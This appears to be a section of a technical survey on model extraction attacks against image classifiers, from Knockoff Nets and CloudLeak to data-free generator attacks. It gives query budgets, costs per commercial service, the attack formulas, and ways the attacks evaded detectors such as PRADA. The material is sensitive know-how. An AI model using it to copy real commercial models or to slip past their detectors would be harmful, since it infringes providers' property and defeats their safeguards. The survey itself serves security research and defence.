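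Suppose a target with three classes returns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, its average probabilities over recent queries are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and the surrogate predicts 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The certainty reward is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, the diversity reward is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and the loss reward is 0.89. To combine the rewards, an attacker first rescales each one to run from 0 to 1.

Researchers in active learning, the study of which examples to label next, often favour examples that leave a model uncertain. In this attack, that approach worked less well than rewarding certainty, because the photographs that left the target uncertain were mostly irrelevant to its task.

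### Accuracy after 60,000 queries

The researchers trained four targets, all ResNet-34s, a common 34-layer design. Both the targets and the surrogates started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. One query pool was ImageNet, and another was 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The table gives the share of each target's classes that also appeared as categories in the pool.

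| Target task | Classes | Training images | Also in ImageNet | Also in OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 23,300 | 42% | 44% |
| Bird species | 200 | 6,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 14,300 | 15% | 6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 34,100 | 0% | 0% |

A third pool of 2.2 million images combined both collections with the training sets of all four targets. The next table gives accuracy after 60,000 queries.

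| Target task | Target | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, adaptive | Combined pool, random | Combined pool, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 76.6% | 82.7% |
| Bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 68.3% | 76.3% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% | 48.9% | 48.3% |

Random photographs from OpenImages did about as well as those from ImageNet. Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large, varied collection would serve.

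The effect of lacking the original training data is clearest for the bird classifier. When the researchers queried it with its 6,000 training photographs, the surrogate reached 70.3% accuracy. With random ImageNet photographs, the surrogate reached 68.0% but needed 60,000 queries, ten times as many.

The 1% overlap understates how closely the ImageNet photographs were related to the target's birds, because it counts only close matches between category names. ImageNet's single hummingbird category, for example, does not count towards the target's three hummingbird species. The adaptive strategy also soon found the pool's finches, juncos and buntings. The eye scans are a better test, since neither public collection has anything like them. The surrogate for the eye-scan classifier kept 82% of the target's accuracy, but guessing among five equally common classes would score 20%. The surrogate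 achieved about 73% of the target's gain over guessing.

The adaptive strategy had its strongest result on the combined pool, where 10,000 queries to the bird classifier matched what random selection achieved with 60,000. But that pool contained the target's own training photographs, and the strategy learned to find them. With OpenImages, which an attacker could obtain, the largest saving the researchers highlight was a factor of 1.5 in the queries needed to reach 57% accuracy on birds. Their table also shows that the strategy reduced accuracy on eye scans with two of the three pools, although they describe its gains as consistent across targets. The eye-scan classifier gave confident answers whatever the input, so the certainty reward carried little information.

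The attack may need fewer queries than its budget of 60,000, and going above that seems to add little. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) repeated the attack with 100,000 random ImageNet photographs. Its surrogates had 97% of their targets' accuracy on general objects and 91% on birds, compared with 96% and 89% in the original study. The two teams trained separate targets, so differences this small may be due to chance.

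### When the target returns less than full probabilities

Orekondy and colleagues also limited what the object classifier returned. With hard labels alone, the surrogate kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with full probabilities. It kept 91% with scores for the top two classes and 96% with scores for the top five. Rounding every probability to two decimals reduced accuracy by about 1%. A service that returns only a few top scores is therefore not much harder to copy than one that returns them all.

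Hard labels reduced the surrogates' accuracy far more in the re-test. The table shows the accuracy of the surrogates that Atli and colleagues trained with each kind of answer.

| Target task | Classes | Full probabilities | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
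| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

The researchers attribute the damage to the number of classes, since naming one species out of 200 discards more information than naming one grade out of five. That explanation fits the bird results, but the CIFAR-10 surrogate lost 17.5 percentage points with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign surrogate lost less than one with 43. The bird surrogate was also weak before the researchers removed the probabilities, scoring 54.8% compared with 70.9% in their main experiment. Its fall to 18.0% may therefore be worse than an attacker should expect, but it suggests that the attack depends heavily on probabilities when the classes are many and similar.

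### A commercial face service for about $30

Orekondy and colleagues then copied a commercial service that estimates facial characteristics. Such services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, and the researchers reported a cost of about $30, which would buy 15,000 to 30,000 queries. The surrogates reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

Unlike the attacker in the main experiments, this one knew what the classes meant and used photographs related to the task. The service returned nothing for a picture without a face, so the researchers sent faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, or faces cropped from OpenImages. Both are problem-domain data under the categories in the first section. The OpenImages faces were more varied and produced the better surrogate, which scored 82% on both test sets.

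The researchers had no independent test set either. They had the service label about 5,000 images and screened the labels by hand, so the score measures something closer to fidelity than to accuracy. The $30 excludes the cost of collecting the photographs and training the surrogate.

### Copycat CNN and ActiveThief

*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) copied classifiers with random unlabelled images a few months before the first version of Knockoff Nets. The attack has no rule for selecting images and, according to Oliynyk and colleagues, uses only hard labels. With images from outside the problem domain, every copy reached at least 93.7% of the target's performance. Adding images from the problem domain raised this to at least 98.6%. A copy of Microsoft's commercial emotion recognition service reached 97.3%. These results are evidence that unrelated images can be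 enough, but the headline figures come without a query count, so they give little indication of how many images an attacker needs.

*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) paid more attention to the number of queries. Its attacker works in rounds, using active learning to choose which photographs from a public pool to send next. The attack sent 10% to 30% of the pool, and an earlier version, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), gives the upper figure as 30,000 samples. That version used only the top prediction and reports results 4.7 times as good as a baseline that sent random noise. The baseline is weak, since Papernot and colleagues had already found that surrogates trained on noise did not learn. ActiveThief also evaded the PRADA detector, probably because natural photographs, unlike crafted ones, do not lie at a fixed distance from one another.

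### Targets that did not start from ImageNet

In most of these experiments, both the target and the surrogate were pretrained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on this by training two smaller targets from scratch, one on traffic signs and one on CIFAR-10. The attacker again sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs and received a probability for every class.

| Target | Target accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
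|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

VGG-16 is an older design, quite different from ResNet-34. Against the pretrained targets, switching from ResNet-34 to VGG-16 lowered the score by about 5 percentage points. The gap between the pretrained targets and the others is much larger, at 27 to 40 points, so a mismatch in architecture alone is unlikely to explain it. The targets trained from scratch also had far fewer layers and a different training procedure, so the effect of pretraining itself has to be judged from the controlled tests discussed later.

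Even 61.4% is much higher than the result from crafted queries. Moshruba and Parsa's surrogate agreed with a CIFAR-10 classifier on 24.4% of test photographs after 102,400 queries with altered images. The two attacks used almost the same number of queries, but the attacker with ImageNet also had a pretrained surrogate and soft labels, so the ImageNet photographs account for only part of the improvement.

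The surrogate's accuracy also depends on the choice of pool. When Atli and colleagues sent eye scans to the other four pretrained targets, the surrogates' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even a varied pool can provide too few examples of some classes. The CIFAR-10 target labelled few ImageNet photographs as horses, and the surrogate recognised 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the target.

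Off-task photographs can also be easy to detect. Atli and colleagues built a filter that judges each query separately, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. They trained it to distinguish the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. It caught 99% of the attack queries to the sign and eye-scan classifiers and passed 99% of legitimate ones. It did equally well when the attacker switched to OpenImages. Both figures were 93% for the bird classifier. The filter did worse for the general-object classifier, catching 63% of attack queries and wrongly blocking 44% of legitimate ones, because ImageNet contains many of the same objects.

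An attacker who knows the task could avoid the filter by sending relevant photographs. Atli and colleagues conclude that such an attacker can copy complex models without detection. They did not test this, but it is plausible. A filter for unrelated photographs should let through bird pictures sent to a bird classifier, and relevant photographs should also make a better surrogate.

### Publicly released models

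Researchers usually train their own target models, which tend to be weaker than the best models available. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, instead collected 910 image classifiers released by others and tried to copy 389 of them. They gave the attacker full probabilities and half of the target's training data, which made the attacker much stronger than in Knockoff Nets. For an ImageNet classifier, querying with half the training set takes about 640,000 queries.

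Surrogates reached 95% of the target's accuracy on photographs of house numbers and 80% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, their accuracy averaged 36.3%, about half of the targets' 73.1%. When the researchers replaced the training data with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, the surrogates' average accuracy fell by a further 19.0% for CIFAR-10 targets, 27.8% for house numbers and 41.7% for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

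More accurate targets were harder to copy. Among the ImageNet classifiers, the correlation between the target's accuracy and the surrogate's was −0.84. The surrogate of RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million parameters, was only 25.6% accurate. The designs date from 2012 to 2022, and the attack also worked less well on the newer ones, possibly because they are more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues used a small surrogate, an 18-layer ResNet trained for 30 passes over the data. In a footnote, they attribute the higher bird scores in Knockoff Nets to its use of ImageNet pretraining for both models. A larger surrogate did worse in their tests, whereas larger pretrained networks did better in Knockoff Nets. A large network without pretraining probably needs more data than these attackers had. The low scores are therefore good evidence that a small surrogate trained only on the target's answers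 performs poorly, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who starts from a strong public model.

Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* ran it in 2026 with adaptive selection and a loss-based reward. The attacker drew its queries from a fifth of the dataset that also supplied the target's training data, so the study does not test whether unrelated photographs can copy a current model.

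### What accuracy leaves out

*D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence, notes that surrogates built for making adversarial examples are much less accurate than those built as working copies, as in Knockoff Nets. Oliynyk and colleagues list twelve studies that report transferability, and ActiveThief, by Pal and colleagues, is the only one of this section's four attack studies on that list. It reports a higher transferability rate than earlier attacks, for perturbations of up to 0.25.

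Juuti and colleagues' results on traffic signs suggest that a surrogate with 90% of the target's accuracy could still be a poor source of adversarial examples. Shared ImageNet pretraining might help an attacker, since it was associated with higher transfer among deepfake detectors. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues attacked their public models with adversarial examples made on an 18-layer network trained on the same data but not on the target's answers. At a perturbation of 0.01, the targets generally lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy.

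## Commercial image services copied with altered images: CloudLeak

In *CloudLeak*, presented at a security conference in February 2020, Yu, Yang and colleagues copied image classifiers on five commercial platforms with 1,500 to 3,320 queries each. Their attacker sends images relevant to the task, altered so that the surrogate classifies them with low confidence. They report prices for four of the six copies, between $1.00 and $7.65, compared with about $30 for the face service copied in *Knockoff Nets*. They call the copies "near-perfect" in reference to their accuracy, but did not report how often the copies agreed with the targets or test whether adversarial examples made on the copies fooled the targets.

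### How the attack works

The surrogate starts as a public pretrained network. CloudLeak used ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, for flowers and VGGFace, trained to recognise 2,622 people, for facial emotions. The attacker keeps the early layers, which turn pixels into features such as edges and textures, and retrains only the last few layers on the target's answers. This leaves much less to learn from a couple of thousand queries.

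The attacker then takes real images and alters each one until the surrogate gets it wrong, but only just. Such an image lies close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's label shows whether the boundary is in the right place. Jacobian-based augmentation, used in the digit attacks, had a similar purpose but moved every pixel by a fixed step. FeatureFool, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, instead works on the features that a hidden layer of the surrogate computes. It takes a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_t$ from another class, and searches for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

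$$d(x', x_s) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; D(\phi(x'), \phi(x_t)) - D(\phi(x'), \phi(x_s)) + M\big).$$

Here $d$ measures the change in the pixels, $\phi$ gives an image's features, $D$ is the distance between two sets of features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The second term is a penalty that falls to zero once the features of $x'$ are closer to the guide's than to the source's by at least $M$. Suppose $M = 1$. If $x'$ is at distance 5 from the guide and 2 from the source, the penalty is $5 - 2 + 1 = 4$. If the distances are 2 and 5, the sum is $2 - 5 + 1 = -2$, so the penalty is zero. A neutral face altered in this way can take on the features of a happy one while still looking neutral to a person.

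Finally, active learning picks the images to send. From a pool $U$ of candidates, it chooses those with the lowest confidence $\kappa$ in the predicted class:

$$x^\star \in \arg\min_{x' \in U} \kappa(x')$$

The paper defines $\kappa$ using the target's weights, which the attacker cannot see, so the attack presumably uses the surrogate's confidence instead. The paper's pseudocode also has no selection step. In each round, the attacker alters a new random batch of images, sends all of them to the target, and retrains the surrogate on the answers. It is therefore unclear how much selection took place beyond altering every image to have low confidence.

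Yu and colleagues justify the approach with a simple case. If a flat boundary separates two classes in $p$ dimensions, about $p$ points on the boundary are enough to locate it, whereas random points reveal much less. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so by this reasoning alone the attack would need about 150,000 queries. It uses 2,000, largely because the pretrained layers have already reduced each image to far fewer useful features.

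### Queries, prices and accuracy

The table gives the result at the largest budget for each target, with FeatureFool images wherever the paper names the method.

| Platform and task | Classes | Target trained by | Queries | Price | Surrogate accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 43 | Researchers | 2,150 | $2.15 | 76.05% | 77.93% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 102 | Researchers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 88.14% | 90.69% |
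| Clarifai, offensive images | 2 | Company | 1,500 | $1.80 | 91.60% | 92.10% |
| Face++, facial emotions | 7 | Company | 2,000 | $1.00 | 70.76% | 72.10% |
| IBM, faces of known people | 83 | Researchers | 3,320 | not given | 83.73% | 84.94% |
| Google, flowers | 102 | Researchers | 2,550 | not given | 88.14% | 89.22% |

The prices work out at $0.50 to $3.00 per 1,000 queries, which is plausible for the time, since *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists comparable services from Amazon and Google at $1.30 and $1.50 per 1,000. *CloudLeak* does not explain why Microsoft's flower queries cost three times as much as its traffic-sign queries. The prices also exclude the cost of collecting images and of the researchers' server, which had four graphics cards. In a talk on the same work, also called *CloudLeak*, Jin, Yu and Ho (2020) concluded that this kind of stealing is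 "possible and cheap".

### Altered and unaltered images at the same budget

The researchers compared FeatureFool with unaltered images and with three existing methods of altering images. The strongest of these was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that makes the model choose a wrong class with a set level of confidence. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy.

| Target | Queries | Unaltered | Carlini-Wagner | FeatureFool |
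|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | 430 | 10.21% | 12.10% | 15.96% |
| | 1,290 | 45.30% | 61.25% | 66.91% |
| | 2,150 | 70.03% | 74.94% | 76.05% |
| Flowers (Microsoft) | 510 | 26.27% | 29.41% | 31.86% |
| | 1,530 | 64.02% | 69.22% | 72.35% |
| | 2,550 | 79.22% | 89.20% | 88.14% |
| Offensive images (Clarifai) | 500 | 65.10% | 71.50% | 76.20% |
| | 1,000 | 72.30% | 85.10% | 87.10% |
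| | 1,500 | 76.10% | 89.70% | 91.60% |
| Emotions (Face++) | 680 | 26.10% | 42.08% | 44.00% |
| | 1,360 | 43.14% | 67.23% | 65.33% |
| | 2,000 | 58.10% | 71.19% | 70.76% |

Altered images produced more accurate surrogates than unaltered ones at every query budget, but FeatureFool was not clearly better than the older Carlini-Wagner attack. At the largest budgets, surrogates trained on unaltered images reached 81% to 90% of their targets' accuracy. Interpolation between the table rows suggests that FeatureFool matched the best unaltered result with about a quarter fewer queries for signs and flowers, 44% fewer for emotions and two-thirds fewer for offensive images.

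These savings are much smaller than the ones Yu and colleagues emphasise. They compare their roughly 3,000 queries with 66,000 for Copycat CNN and 102,000 for Tramèr's team, but those earlier attacks had different targets and data. When Yu's team ran older methods against its own targets, Jacobian-based augmentation reached 81.76% on flowers with 2,550 queries, while FeatureFool needed about 2,000 for the same score.

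The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Google's flower classifier had almost the same accuracy as Microsoft's, and the researchers copied both with the same kind of surrogate and the same number of queries. Surrogates trained on FeatureFool images scored 88.14% in both cases, but those trained on unaltered images scored 79.22% for Microsoft and 60.10% for Google. CloudLeak doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a difference of 19 percentage points is unusual.

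The comparison isolates only the effect of the alterations. CloudLeak reports no experiment that trains a surrogate from scratch or turns active learning off, so the contributions of pretraining and active learning remain unknown. Among the pretrained networks the researchers compared, AlexNet, the oldest, did worst, and VGGFace did best on emotion recognition, which suggests that pretraining on a related task helps.

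Pretraining probably matters most at query budgets as small as CloudLeak's. In a later paper, *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues sent 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to each of three targets. A pretrained surrogate then agreed with the targets on 81% to 83% of test images, compared with 48% to 51% for a smaller network trained from scratch. After 45,000 queries, the gap had shrunk to between 1 and 5 percentage points. The two surrogates also differed in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

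The same researchers tested altered images and active learning separately, using pictures from an image generator. With 1,000 queries, altering the pictures reduced the surrogate's agreement with all three targets by 0.5 to 2.8 points, while active learning changed agreement by between −1.8 and +1.9 points. Active learning helped consistently only from 10,000 queries, adding 3 to 5 points. They suggest that a surrogate trained on very few images cannot yet be used to identify which others would be informative. Their pictures were simpler than real photographs, so the alterations may work better on real ones. The results give little support for active learning at around 2,000 queries.

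### How close the copies came

"Near-perfect" refers to the surrogate's accuracy divided by the target's. For emotions, that is 70.76% over 72.10%, or 98.14%. This ratio doesn't measure fidelity, the share of images on which the two models agree. Two models with those accuracies could agree on 43% to 99% of the test images. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) credits *CloudLeak* with 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy against Face++, but those numbers match *CloudLeak*'s result for unaltered images, where 81% is the ratio of the two accuracies.

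Some of the targets were also weak. The traffic-sign target was 77.93% accurate, while a classifier that Atli and colleagues trained on the same German signs reached 98.1%. Only two of the six targets, Clarifai's and Face++'s, were models that a company had built for its customers. The researchers made the other four by uploading public image collections to the platforms, and the attacker used different images from the same distribution. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore list the study under both original and problem-domain data.

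Those collections come with labels, so this attacker could have trained a surrogate on the true labels without sending any queries. CloudLeak does not test that option, but *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on CIFAR-10. Surrogates trained on the target's probabilities, on its hard labels and on the true labels reached nearly the same accuracy. With a tenth of the target's training images, they scored about 79%, compared with 95.54% for the target. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target serves mostly as a labelling service for an attacker with data like the target's own. If so, CloudLeak's results on signs and flowers are better evidence of how few labels a pretrained network needs than of what altered queries can extract.

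Clarifai and Face++ are better tests because the attacker did not have their training data. But the Clarifai task has only two classes, so random guessing would score 50% on the balanced test set. The attacker's 1,500 pictures and the 1,000 test pictures also both came from GitHub, so the surrogate was tested on pictures similar to the attacker's. For Face++, the attacker used KDEF, a collection of 4,900 photographs of 70 people posing seven expressions.

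Liang and colleagues later copied Face++ with the same collection, KDEF, using unaltered images and a surrogate trained from scratch. The surrogate matched Face++ on 74% of held-out KDEF photographs but only 38% to 48% of photographs in three other collections. Subjects in KDEF exaggerate their expressions, which probably makes the collection easy to learn but unrepresentative of ordinary faces. A surrogate trained on a larger and more varied collection, with about 27,000 queries, matched Face++ on 66% to 68% of photographs in each of the four collections. CloudLeak's 2,000 queries may therefore have produced a surrogate that copies Face++ well on posed portraits but much less accurately on everyday pictures.

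### Altered queries on live services

Liang and colleagues also tested whether altered queries help against live emotion services. With 2,048 queries to Face++ on RAFDB, a collection of everyday faces, the surrogate agreed with the service on 47.9% of test images using unaltered queries and about 45% using altered ones. Against Amazon's service, altered queries made little difference on one collection and raised agreement by about 5 percentage points on another. Active learning improved agreement with Microsoft's service by less than 1 point at best and often reduced it.

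These results show that the gains in *CloudLeak* depend on the service, the images and the surrogate. They do not directly refute the paper, because the researchers did not try FeatureFool. Their surrogates also normally started from scratch, so the early images would have been altered using a poorly placed decision boundary.

They also provide some evidence on adversarial examples, which *CloudLeak* lacks. In the tests on RAFDB with 2,048 queries, the surrogate and the live service gave the same answer to only 16% to 23% of adversarial examples. A service that changes its answer to a different wrong emotion counts as disagreeing, so this figure is not the transferability rate defined earlier. It suggests that an attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer would seldom get it.

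### Detection and changes to the services

Yu and colleagues tested their queries against the PRADA detector, which checks for unnatural distances between a customer's images. Adjusting the margin $M$ made the distances look more natural, and PRADA did not detect FeatureFool at the more lenient thresholds. At stricter thresholds, it detected the attack after 110 to 350 queries, well before the surrogate was useful. But on flowers, the strictest threshold also had a false alarm rate of up to 93%, which is too high for a commercial service. The researchers' own detector examines each image separately and recognised altered inputs with an average success rate of up to 91%. An attacker could avoid it by sending unaltered images, but would need the extra queries estimated above.

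The researchers reported their findings to all five companies in December 2019 and January 2020. Face++ replied and encouraged them to test its other services, but there is little sign that it changed its emotion model soon afterwards. Liang and colleagues found that more than 99% of Face++'s labels stayed the same from year to year in answers recorded from 2020 to 2022. Microsoft's emotion service, which Copycat CNN had copied, changed about 4% of its labels on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. Microsoft has since closed that service over concerns about stereotyping and discrimination, so nobody can repeat the attack on it.

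## Image classifiers copied without real data: budgets in the millions

An attacker who has no real images can train a second network to generate the queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) and *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) copied CIFAR-10 classifiers this way. *Data-Free Model Extraction* used 20 million queries to train a surrogate with 88.1% accuracy, and *MAZE* used 30 million to reach 89.85%. Both teams attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, and both attacks need the target to return a probability for every class.

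Truong and colleagues first measured how much accuracy a surrogate loses when the attacker sends poorly suited images. They sent up to 50,000 distinct images from each of several collections to a CIFAR-10 classifier and to a classifier of photographed house numbers (SVHN). The table gives the surrogates' accuracy.

| Images sent | CIFAR-10 target (95.5%) | House-number target (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
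| The target's own collection | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.5% | not given |
| The other target's collection | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

CIFAR-100 worked well because its photographs come from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10's. Almost any images worked for the house-number classifier. The researchers argue that the most valuable models are often trained on data that is hard to imitate, so attackers may have no suitable data to send them.

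### A generator and a surrogate with opposite goals

The generator $G$ is a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The attacker sends the image to the target, gives it to the surrogate as well, and measures how far the two answers differ. Training then alternates between two steps. One adjusts the surrogate to reduce the disagreement, and the other adjusts the generator to increase it:

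$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{G}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{k} \big|v_k(G(z)) - s_k(G(z))\big|\Big]$$

Here $v_k$ and $s_k$ are the logits, the raw scores that the target and the surrogate $\hat f$ compute for class $k$ before converting them to probabilities. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to produce new kinds of image to keep the disagreement high. The images do not need to be recognizable, and those that Truong and colleagues printed look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

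The target returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit plus a constant that is the same for every class. Truong and colleagues found that a classifier's logits average almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the log probabilities removes the constant. For probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and the recovered logits are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Without this correction, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached only 73.2% accuracy.

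Kariyappa and colleagues instead measured disagreement using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. When Truong and colleagues used this divergence in their own attack, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 76.7%. They attribute the drop to the divergence's gradient, which shrinks as the surrogate approaches the target and leaves the generator little to learn from.

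### Where the queries go

Training the surrogate costs one query per image. Training the generator costs more, because the attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed, and this depends on the target's gradient. Both teams estimate it by forward differences, a finite-difference method. The attacker moves the image slightly in a random direction, queries the target again and records the change in the disagreement $L$:

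$$\hat\nabla_x L(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\;u_i$$

The $u_i$ are $m$ random directions of length 1, $\epsilon$ is a small step such as 0.001, and $d$ is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If the disagreement rises from 2.000 to 2.003 over a step of 0.001, the slope in that direction is 3. The factor $d$ compensates for the small share of the gradient that a random direction captures on average. The attacker then passes the estimate back through the generator to update its weights. This step requires no queries because the attacker owns the generator.

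Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries per image, one for the original and one for each direction. With $B$ images in a batch, $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ surrogate steps, one round of training costs

$$B\,\big[\,n_G(m+1) + n_S\,\big]$$

queries. The table works this out for the settings in the two papers.

| | Truong and colleagues | Kariyappa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 256 | 128 |
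| Generator steps | 1 | 1 |
| Random directions | 1 | 10 |
| Surrogate steps | 5 | 5 |
| Queries for the generator | 512 | 1,408 |
| Queries for the surrogate | 1,280 | 640 |
| Queries per round | 1,792 | 2,048 |
| Rounds within the budget | about 11,200 | about 14,600 |

A single random direction in 3,072 dimensions gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, because it is almost at right angles to the true one. But the estimate always points towards more disagreement between the surrogate and the target model, and over thousands of rounds that was enough to train the surrogate. When Truong and colleagues randomly reversed the estimate half of the time, the surrogate's accuracy never exceeded 20%.

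The teams disagree on how many directions to use when estimating the target's gradient. Truong and colleagues needed 10 million queries to reach 85% on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues did best with ten on CIFAR-10, but with one on images of house numbers and clothing. The results may differ because the teams measured disagreement between the surrogate and the target differently. Better gradient estimates would not have helped much. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave their attack the target's true gradient, accuracy rose by an average of 3.8% at reduced budgets, and the difference was negligible at 30 million queries.

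### Results by dataset

*Data-Free Model Extraction* sets default budgets of 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 2 million for house numbers, and these are the figures usually cited. The per-sample figures below assume that the target models were trained on the standard training sets, which contain 50,000 images for CIFAR-10, 73,257 for house numbers, 39,209 for traffic signs and 60,000 for clothing.

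| Target task | Study | Queries | Per training sample | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | 400 | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| House numbers | Truong and colleagues | 2 million | 27 | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 600 | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| House numbers | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 410 | 95.25% | 94.32% |
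| Traffic signs | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 765 | 97.43% | 88.31% |
| Clothing | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 500 | 91.04% | 82.9% |

Some of these budgets were larger than the attack needed. Kariyappa and colleagues' surrogate for a house-number classifier reached 95% of the target's accuracy after about 5 million queries. On CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues gained only 1.8 percentage points of accuracy by increasing the budget from 20 million to 30 million queries.

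The budgets leave out the queries that Truong and colleagues spent tuning the attack's settings, so they understate the total. The researchers warn that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings. Their attempt to reproduce MAZE shows this sensitivity, reaching 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about half the published score. The MAZE researchers had declined their request for the original code.

Attackers need far fewer queries when they have real photographs. In Truong and colleagues' first experiment, 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs were enough to train a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy from a target with 95.5%. Without photographs, they needed up to 400 times as many queries, and the surrogate was less accurate.

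Even a few real images reduce the queries an attack needs. Kariyappa and colleagues gave their attacker 100 of the target's training images and added a network that scores how closely the generated images resemble them. The queries needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy fell from 30 million to 1.25 million for traffic signs and from 30 million to 10 million for CIFAR-10. The older method of Papernot and colleagues, which alters the real images directly, reached only 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it started with 100 images.

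### Hard labels and free generator training

Forward differences fail when the target returns only hard labels, because a step of 0.001 almost never changes the top class. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) avoids the problem by training the generator without the target. A third network, the discriminator, pushes the generated images towards a reference collection, which can be as simple as 50,000 computer-drawn greyscale pictures of triangles, rectangles and ellipses. A second term keeps the generator from producing the same few classes over and over:

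$$L_{\text{div}} = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the surrogate's average probability for class $j$ over a batch. With ten classes, the sum is 0 when the surrogate assigns every image to the same class with probability 1, and −2.30 when the average probabilities are equal, so minimising it spreads the images across the classes. Including this term raised the surrogate's accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

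The DFMS attack trained a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 84.51% accuracy, using 8 million hard-label queries plus an initial 100,000. An earlier hard-label method used 4 billion queries, or 80,000 per training sample, and reached 50.18% on a similar target.

Two attacks published in 2023 went back to disagreement but measured it between two surrogates, $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$. They are *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) and *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023). If the two surrogates give different answers to an image, at least one of them must differ from the target $f$. More precisely,

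$$\big\|\hat f_1(x) - \hat f_2(x)\big\| \;\le\; \big\|\hat f_1(x) - f(x)\big\| + \big\|\hat f_2(x) - f(x)\big\| .$$

If the two surrogates disagree strongly on an image, their total error against the target model must also be large, so they can learn from that image. The attacker owns both surrogates and can compute the gradient of their disagreement exactly, so training the generator requires no queries. With Truong and colleagues' settings, a round would need 1,280 queries instead of 1,792. The method also works with hard labels. Its weakness is that the generator is not rewarded for producing images on which both surrogates make the same mistake. Rosenthal and colleagues mention this risk but did not observe it in their experiments.

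DisGUIDE also uses the class-diversity term and experience replay, a technique from MAZE in which the attacker retrains the surrogates on earlier images and the target's saved answers. Replay adds computing time but no queries. The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. DFMS used computer-drawn shapes as its reference collection. All the targets were 95.5% to 95.6% accurate.

| Attack | Labels | Queries | Per training sample | Surrogate accuracy |
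|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Soft | 20 million | 400 | 88.1% |
| Sanyal and colleagues (DFMS) | Soft | 20 million | 400 | 91.24% |
| Beetham and colleagues | Soft | 20 million | 400 | 91.34% |
| Rosenthal and colleagues (DisGUIDE) | Soft | 20 million | 400 | 94.02% |
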